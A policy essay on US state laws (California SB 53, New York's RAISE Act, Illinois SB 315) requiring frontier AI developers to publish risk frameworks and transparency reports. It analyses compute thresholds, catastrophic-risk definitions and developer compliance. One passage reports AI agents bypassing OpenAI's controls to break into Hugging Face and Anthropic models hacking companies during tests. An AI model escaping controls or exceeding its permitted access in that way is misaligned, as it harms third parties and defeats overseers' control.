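# Risk Disclosure Rules for US Frontier AI Developers and Their Extension to Other Countries

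## How published risk disclosure became the main US rule for frontier AI

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessment. The laws set few technical safety standards. Each company chooses its own tests and safeguards, describes them publicly, and must then do what it described. The approach grew out of voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. It is now the main binding US rule aimed at the dangers of advanced AI, and it exists only at state level.

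### Models, developers and what outsiders can see

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. Greater capability has come mostly from using more computing power in training, so the state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few organisations can pay for training on that scale. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, used the term in the looser sense of "most capable". It listed models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

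Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone must have to possess the model. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model (an open-weight model). Others keep them on their own servers and sell access (a closed model). Both count as deployment, which means making a model available to third parties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained the trade-off in its analysis of the state's bill. Outsiders can study an open model but can also alter it to cause harm, while a closed model is harder to abuse but does not let independent experts examine its inner workings.

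Developers also use models internally, sometimes for months before release and sometimes with no release planned. This use carries its own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its controls, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Anthropic has reported that some of its models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

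In both cases the developer's own account was a main source of what the public learned, as it is for most safety information about new models. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, for example, disclosed that the company had added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Users could not have learned this by questioning the finished product. Outside researchers can probe a released model, but they do not see its earlier versions, the tests it failed during development, or the models that stay in-house.

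Developers have varied a good deal in how much they voluntarily disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about steps taken to reduce those risks.

### From voluntary promises to state law

The idea of publishing safety plans spread internationally in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and say how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard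 could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out these commitments, except where details would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but said other regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

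California's legislature was already trying something much stronger. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, regulated conduct directly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have:

- required safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut a model down completely
- barred developers from releasing a model if its risks were unreasonable or it could help someone cause critical harm
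- made developers hire outside auditors
- set up a state Board of Frontier Models
- allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat offences.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a risky setting. He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and might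 well have to act alone if Congress did not, but that its rules had to rest on evidence. Yet the law he signed a year later also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires developers to do.

After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics and policy figures, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study that became the California Report, published on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which policymakers would rely on developers' knowledge of their own technology, require them to publish what they know, and give independent parties the means to check it.

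Wiener's second bill, SB 53, adopted the first half of that recommendation more fully than the second. The legislature removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, in a form tougher than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two texts, pointed out that RAISE prohibited the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a rule with no counterpart in SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in March 2026. The act is now much closer to the California law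 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law makes outside evaluation compulsory, a requirement that California had dropped.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared these laws with SB 1047, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, European rules and the industry's own proposals. It found that the most demanding state proposals had failed and that those that became law mirrored what leading companies already did. This overlap helps explain how the laws passed and limits how much they can have changed company practice so far. Anthropic, which backed SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

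No federal statute requires any of this. Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear federal duty to make it public, unless the episode also involves something like a data breach, consumer harm or an effect on investors. A House bill with disclosure, incident-reporting and audit requirements was among eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

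### Why disclosure, and not direct safety rules

The argument for disclosure starts with what developers know. They run the tests and watch the models during training, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that this gives developers the fullest picture of what their models can do. Their report uses older industries as warnings. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the companies paid for campaigns to spread doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company described such projections as speculative. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison is also imperfect because doctors had counted lung cancers without the tobacco industry's help by the 1950s, whereas AI catastrophes that have not happened yet cannot be counted. Developers' internal evidence therefore matters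 more in AI, and outsiders have less to check it against.

Regulators also do not yet know which safeguards work. California's building code can limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches because builders and officials spent generations learning from mistakes, but AI has no equivalent number. Bommasani and colleagues describe current methods for testing models as nascent and ad hoc. They borrow the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, in which regulators must choose between writing a rule early that may be useless and waiting until the damage may already be done. Publishing requirements look attractive in this situation because they oblige developers to do something now without writing a technical standard into law.

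Supporters sometimes overstate this argument. Knowing too little about safeguards is a good reason not to prescribe a particular one, but a weaker reason not to impose a general duty to take reasonable precautions. SB 1047 included a duty roughly like this, and one US Senate proposal would impose one. Courts regularly apply such duties to new technologies, but mostly after someone has been hurt, which is a poor fit for harms on the scale these laws address.

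Publication is also meant to make promises comparable and enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria each, which was possible only because the frameworks were public. SB 53 goes further than the Seoul commitments by adding enforcement. It does not say what standards a framework must contain, but once a large developer has published one, the law requires the company to follow it (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a false statement about following it, risks a fine. Anthropic's letter to the legislature also argued that, without a law, competition would increasingly tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a common requirement removes some of that temptation.

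A company can reduce its risk of a legal penalty for broken promises by promising little, so the penalty gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Finding out how far this has happened requires reading the published documents.

The remaining part of the argument is that what developers disclose now will help governments write better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats this as the central purpose of SB 53 and says outright that the law should not be the final US approach to governing advanced AI. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this is the view of people who helped design the approach. The statute makes some provision for later revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the state's emergency services office must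 publish a yearly summary of reported incidents.

The California Report's account of tobacco regulation gives some cause to doubt that legislators will act on what they learn, because it suggests that a modest first rule can become permanent. The first federal tobacco rule, in 1966, required only a single line of warning on the packet. The companies had lobbied for that line in place of something stronger, and weak federal regulation then overrode tougher state efforts.

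Critics of disclosure laws object that publishing a risk does nothing to prevent it. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. A developer could assess a model, find a serious danger, report it accurately and launch the model the same day, and it would still have complied with those duties if its framework allowed the launch. The California Report says that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is necessary, but the legislature made its deepest cuts to verification.

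In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that the law aims to increase transparency, but that collective safety will also depend in part on developers taking care in proportion to the risks they can foresee. The Legislature thus largely concedes that disclosure alone does not ensure safety. The remaining argument is that disclosure puts indirect pressure on developers through employees whom the law protects when they report dangers, researchers who spot weak tests, customers and investors who read the reports, and courts that can hold a company to what it said it knew. Bommasani and colleagues admit that such effects are hard to measure because they are diffuse. The closest thing to a direct restraint is the framework. California law now binds a company to its Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot bring below a stated threshold, but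 only if the company writes that promise into its framework.

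## Which developers, models and risks the laws cover

Very few companies have to publish anything under these laws. The statutes cover models based on the computing power used to train them and developers based on their revenue, and they limit the harms a developer must consider to a short list. New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost word for word, with a few differences that affect borderline cases.

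### The computing threshold

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A system built only to steer cars would probably not qualify, however much computing power went into it. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

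Engineers estimate this figure with a rule of thumb: training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Only active parameters count because many large models use a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

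6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

This model is over the line by 5%. With the same data, a model of about 476 billion active parameters would sit exactly on it. Modest changes in size or data are enough to reverse the answer:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 500 billion | 30 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
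| 300 billion | 35 trillion | 6.3 × 10^25 | No |
| 50 billion (of 1 trillion in total) | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10^25 | No |

The statutes also count the computing used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Suppose the developer of the second model in the table trains it further on 3 trillion tokens of its own attempts. By the same rule, this adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Generating those attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, or another 3 × 10^24. Including them brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. The statutes count computing "for" reinforcement learning but do not specify whether that includes generating the attempts. The natural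 reading is that it does, since the training cannot happen without them, but a developer this close to the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

Distillation opens a much larger gap. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and give it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Training a distilled model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the threshold. Nothing in the definitions adds the large model's computing to the small model's total, at least when the developer trains the small one from scratch.

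New York's legislature had tried to deal with this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power. CSIS links the clause to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and suggests that legislators removed the clause because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that a rule about distillation would miss. That criticism is fair, but removing the clause left all such models outside the law, distilled or not.

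### The revenue line

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any entity that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would count as large because of the chain's sales. A cloud company with a minority stake in a developer adds its revenue only if the stake gives it control, which SB 53 does not define. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

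SB 53 originally set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly committee's analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York's March 2026 amendment adopted the same figure, replacing a definition based on computing power.

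Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the computing and revenue tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but some also apply to developers below the revenue threshold. For example, a start-up that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it has almost no sales. It must publish basic facts about the model when it releases it, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to write a framework or publish risk assessments. CSIS is therefore not quite right to describe the law as covering only companies above the revenue threshold.

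The civil penalties in California's and New York's acts apply only to large frontier developers, so neither act provides a fine for a start-up that ignores its lighter duties. However, California lets a start-up's employees sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Even a rich company is not a frontier developer if its largest training run used 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If it has one model above the threshold and several just below, it is a large frontier developer, but its framework and risk reports need to cover only the model above it. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the threshold, but the legislature removed them. The law's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

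A company that downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it with very little computing power has no duties under the California and New York laws. The modified model still counts as a frontier model, because the original training run is included in its total computing power. But in both states a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* words this definition more loosely, but it probably leads to the same result.

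The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, exempts the research consortium Empire AI and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. California has no such exemption, although few universities could afford a training run of this size.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer has to assess and report on catastrophic risk, and the definition of that term sets the limits of what it must look for. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

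- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as loss of property.

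This definition mostly excludes mass manipulation. An AI system that covertly shifted the votes of millions of people would kill nobody and destroy no property, and persuasion is not on the list of conduct. The definition covers only some related cases, such as a model that defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one operation without human supervision, because that is theft by false pretence. The EU Code of Practice covers large-scale manipulation, but CSIS found that none of the current US state bills does.

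The conduct test also leaves out some deadly harms. If a criminal group directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, the test would not cover the attack because humans oversaw it. The provision on expert-level help would not apply either, because it is limited to the four listed types of weapons. Harms that accumulate slowly are also left out. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 1,000 people in 1,000 separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a single incident.

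A definition this narrow is defensible. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that problems such as discrimination and surveillance belong in separate laws that govern how people use a system rather than how developers build it. A short list of risks also makes it harder for a company to fill its risk report with minor problems. The argument for separate laws is weaker for manipulation and for cyberattacks directed by a human, because the danger in both comes largely from what the model can do, which developers are well placed to test before release.

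### How many models and companies the laws reach

Outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed the threshold. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which CSIS relied on, put three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

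An older Epoch AI list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Epoch AI labelled the Opus figure speculative and thought the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. By the older list's estimates, the covered developers are xAI and Anthropic rather than xAI and OpenAI.

The estimates conflict because developers often keep the relevant numbers secret. Where a company reveals its model's size and training data, or its hardware and training time, Epoch can calculate the compute fairly directly. Otherwise it may estimate compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the true number would be 1.4 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. Epoch does not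 use this method for reasoning models, which do extra computing when they answer a question, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The laws do little about this secrecy, since developers need not state in their transparency reports how much computing power they used to build a model. Once New York's act takes effect, large frontier developers will have to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will partly remedy the secrecy by showing which companies consider themselves covered.

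The known total of three models is probably an undercount. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with projections ranging from 10 to 80 across its scenarios. The known total is below even the lowest projection, and missing data is an obvious explanation.

Part of the shortfall may be real, however. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5's initial training would have needed 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, but OpenAI used fewer. A model with a smaller initial run may still exceed the legal threshold, because later training counts too.

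The laws cover fewer companies than models, since each leading developer trains several. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the companies as "only a handful of actors".

### The dispute over thresholds

Computing power has advantages as a legal test. Developers plan large training runs months ahead and can calculate the number of operations before spending the money, so they know early whether the law will apply. The calculation costs little and leaves officials little room for favouritism. Training compute also tracks performance on standard tests well enough for Epoch to call it a useful proxy for capability. The revenue threshold then limits the costly duties to companies that can afford them. According to SB 53's findings, one of the law's aims is to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

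The choice of 10^26 in particular is harder to defend. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the number when no model on the market had reached it, and the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it. The center also objects that a fixed number will become less suitable every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that is otherwise fairly friendly to the law, says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 by May 2027 and about 1.25 × 10^25 by the start of 2030, far below the threshold.

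Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets are pushing more models over the compute threshold. Epoch's median projection is that more than 200 models will exceed it by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This is the weaker half of the complaint, at least under current state laws, because many of the extra models would come from companies that already have a framework and publish reports. A small developer above the threshold must disclose only a page or so of basic facts.

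Missing a dangerous model is the more serious failure. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The Center for Data Innovation wants to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, write the definition and update it regularly. The definition would cover a small distilled model that could help design a pathogen, but not a huge model without dangerous capabilities.

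Someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. The developer would usually do the testing, with methods that Bommasani and colleagues call nascent, and a company that tested badly could honestly conclude that it was exempt. A developer also could not be sure whether the law would apply before training, when decisions about security and safeguards have to start.

A law can also let an official name particular models to be covered. The European AI Office can do this for models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. An early version of SB 53 had a much weaker equivalent. California's attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal if the attorney general concluded that developers with less money, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would still have required a new statute.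 CSIS considers this slower than the European procedure but more democratic. The legislature removed this requirement, along with a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition by regulation.

Designation would require evidence about models whose developers don't have to report to the state, and companies dislike the uncertainty. Still, adding designation to a compute threshold looks better than using either alone. Most developers could tell from their compute use whether the law covered them, and the state could act on an exceptional small model without waiting for a new law.

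A pending Michigan bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing power if its developer had also spent over $100 million on developing models in the previous year. That would include a well-funded company whose final training run was relatively cheap because it had already worked out how to train the model through hundreds of experiments. Outsiders would find these sums no easier to check than a count of operations.

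For now, California relies on a yearly review of its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its Department of Technology must complete the first review by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify.

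A compute threshold fits the preference for simple tests that work in advance much better than a capability test does. But outsiders cannot easily verify how much compute a developer used unless the state requires developers to publish the figure.

The department can only recommend changes, and the Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature each time the threshold goes out of date. Annual reports in New York and Illinois may also propose changes to those states' acts, but the first are not due until 2028 and 2029.

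The bigger change may come from recommendations that the Governor of California announced on 18 November 2026 for baseline safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals and not law, but they would extend regulation well beyond the few companies that the present definitions cover. Ziosi and colleagues, who published eight days earlier, list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

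## What a developer must publish

A company that meets both the computing and revenue tests must publish two kinds of document. Its frontier AI framework is a standing plan for managing catastrophic risk across all its frontier models. Its transparency reports each cover one model and summarise what the company found when it applied the plan. New York and Illinois took nearly all their wording on these documents from California's SB 53.

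### The frontier AI framework

The California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, carry it out, comply with it and display it prominently on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. Standards: how it builds national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice into the framework.
2. Thresholds: how it defines the point at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks whether a model has reached that point. A company may use several tiers.
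3. Safeguards: how it reduces the risk, given what those checks found.
4. Release decisions: how it reviews the assessments and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.
5. Outside assessors: how it uses third parties to assess the risks and to judge whether the safeguards work.
6. Updates: what would make it revise the framework, and how it decides that it has changed a model enough to owe a new transparency report.
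7. Security: how it stops outsiders or its own staff from altering or stealing the weights of unreleased models.
8. Incidents: how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.
9. Internal governance: how it makes sure that its staff carry out all of these processes.
10. Internal use: how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

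The most important parts of what a developer publishes are its thresholds, safeguards and release decisions. For example, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold when it can guide someone with basic training through making a known biological weapon. The company would test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would add stronger filters and access controls, then decide whether those protections were good enough for release.

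The legislature set the scale and kinds of harm to guard against, but each company decides what likelihood of harm calls for action, which model abilities signal that harm, which tests to run, and what score counts as a pass. A California Assembly committee's analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach".

The instruction to describe an approach also allows a company to do very little. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the three acts, treats the item on outside assessors as a requirement to write a policy, not a duty to hire anyone. A company could probably comply by explaining that its own staff do the testing. But SB 53 requires more than a statement of good intentions, because it defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic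 risks".

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it changes nothing, it need not publish anything, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful review from no review. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can work under the new version for that long before the public sees it. SB 53 does not define "material" or require advance notice or anyone's approval, and even a weak justification seems to satisfy the rule.

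### How OpenAI filled in the ten items

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code of Practice. It draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on the risk management framework of NIST, the US government's standards agency. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" these documents but does not promise to meet them.

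OpenAI sets its thresholds in three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

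The wording of Tier 2 shows how much such choices matter. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A company that measured against everything available today, including rival chatbots, could find that an identical model adds much less danger. SB 53 prescribes no baseline, but its definition of catastrophic risk discourages including rival chatbots in one, because it exempts only information that people could get from a source other than a foundation model.

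To decide whether a model has reached a tier, OpenAI first runs tests for which it has set performance levels in advance. It then weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and reaches what it calls a "holistic judgment". If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. The framework describes this process but does not give the scores that would count. There are good reasons to keep judgement in the process, since a model may do badly on a test only because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it. But an outsider who sees a test result cannot work out what OpenAI ought to conclude from it.

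Parts of the framework are unfinished. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it. This does not matter in California, because the state's law does not cover manipulation. The law does cover loss of control, however, and OpenAI says that most of its tiers for that risk may also change substantially.

The security items are more concrete. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs who uses them. It handles incidents through a separate response plan. Chapters on outside experts, who is responsible for what, and changes to the framework cover most of the remaining items.

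OpenAI's framework matches SB 53 least well on internal use. SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to all catastrophic risk from in-house models, and gives evasion of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies the framework's risk processes to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases" and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. An unreleased model that helped an employee design a pathogen would seem to fall outside that scope. OpenAI could argue that describing a limited approach still satisfies the law, and SB 53's wording gives that argument some support.

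### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or at the same moment. The report must give seven basic facts:

- the developer's website
- a way for a member of the public to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
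- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Most companies would put these facts in a product announcement anyway. They include almost nothing about danger, so a start-up with an extremely capable model can comply without mentioning catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The content of the report therefore depends on the framework. If a framework requires thorough testing of biological risk but only a brief check on loss of control, the developer will have much to summarise about biological risk and very little about loss of control.

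SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments and sets no minimum length or level of detail. "The model did not reach our threshold for cyberattacks" is arguably a summary of a result, as is a ten-page account with scores, sample sizes and known weaknesses. The legislature encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports but expressly did not require it.

A developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card or another larger document. This spares companies from writing everything twice, and it suited those that already published cards. However, the developer does not have to label which parts of a card the law requires, so a reader may have to search a long document to check whether all the summaries are there.

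A developer owes a transparency report only once it deploys a model. Giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, but giving a few chosen customers early access for their own work does. A model that never leaves the company needs no transparency report, although a large developer must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

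A developer may publish its report at the moment it releases a model, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read the report beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, the day of the launch. The overview opens the model's system card, in which OpenAI (2026) reported that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every step. OpenAI released the model, writing that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

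This passage gives a release date, a result and one of the steps OpenAI took in response, which are three of the things SB 53 requires. But "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older, voluntary policy, and not a tier in its legal framework. Its description closely resembles that of Tier 3 for cyber offence. SB 53 requires assessments made under the legal framework, so the passage would be clearer if it also gave the tier.

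Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a simple example of disclosing the involvement of outsiders. It names METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and reports that the findings from METR's testing were consistent with one of Anthropic's own assessments.

### When a changed model needs a new report

A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. SB 53 does not define this phrase. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it sets its own standard and must then follow it. Smaller frontier developers have no framework and therefore no published standard.

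In practice, a company may publish a full card even for a model that it presents as an upgrade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, calls the model an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic based part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound, but any mistake in it carries over to the new model.

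SB 53's reporting duty applies to changes in the model, not to new products built on it. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously may well create risks that a chatbot with the same weights does not. But if OpenAI did not change the model, the appendix probably went beyond what SB 53 required.

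System cards can also need correcting. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it corrected the description of one set of results and the model names on several figures, and listed the changes at the front. SB 53 has no procedure for correcting a transparency report and does not require a developer to revise one when it later changes its mind. The main legal reason to correct a mistake is the ban on false statements.

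### Keeping promises and telling the truth

A large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, even if nobody is harmed. How much this restrains the developer depends on how firmly it worded its commitments. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment process "may take place" throughout a model's life, which it could hardly violate. It also writes that models within the framework's scope undergo a set of evaluations before deployment. If it released such a model without running them, the violation would be easy to prove.

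OpenAI's most important commitment falls between these two. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced them enough. This is close to the promise that companies made at Seoul, and OpenAI has made it enforceable in California by writing it into the framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers and applying "appropriate safety margins". The state would struggle to win a case by arguing that the company should have been more cautious. It would have a much stronger case if internal records showed that OpenAI's reviewers had judged the risk unacceptable and the company had launched the model anyway.

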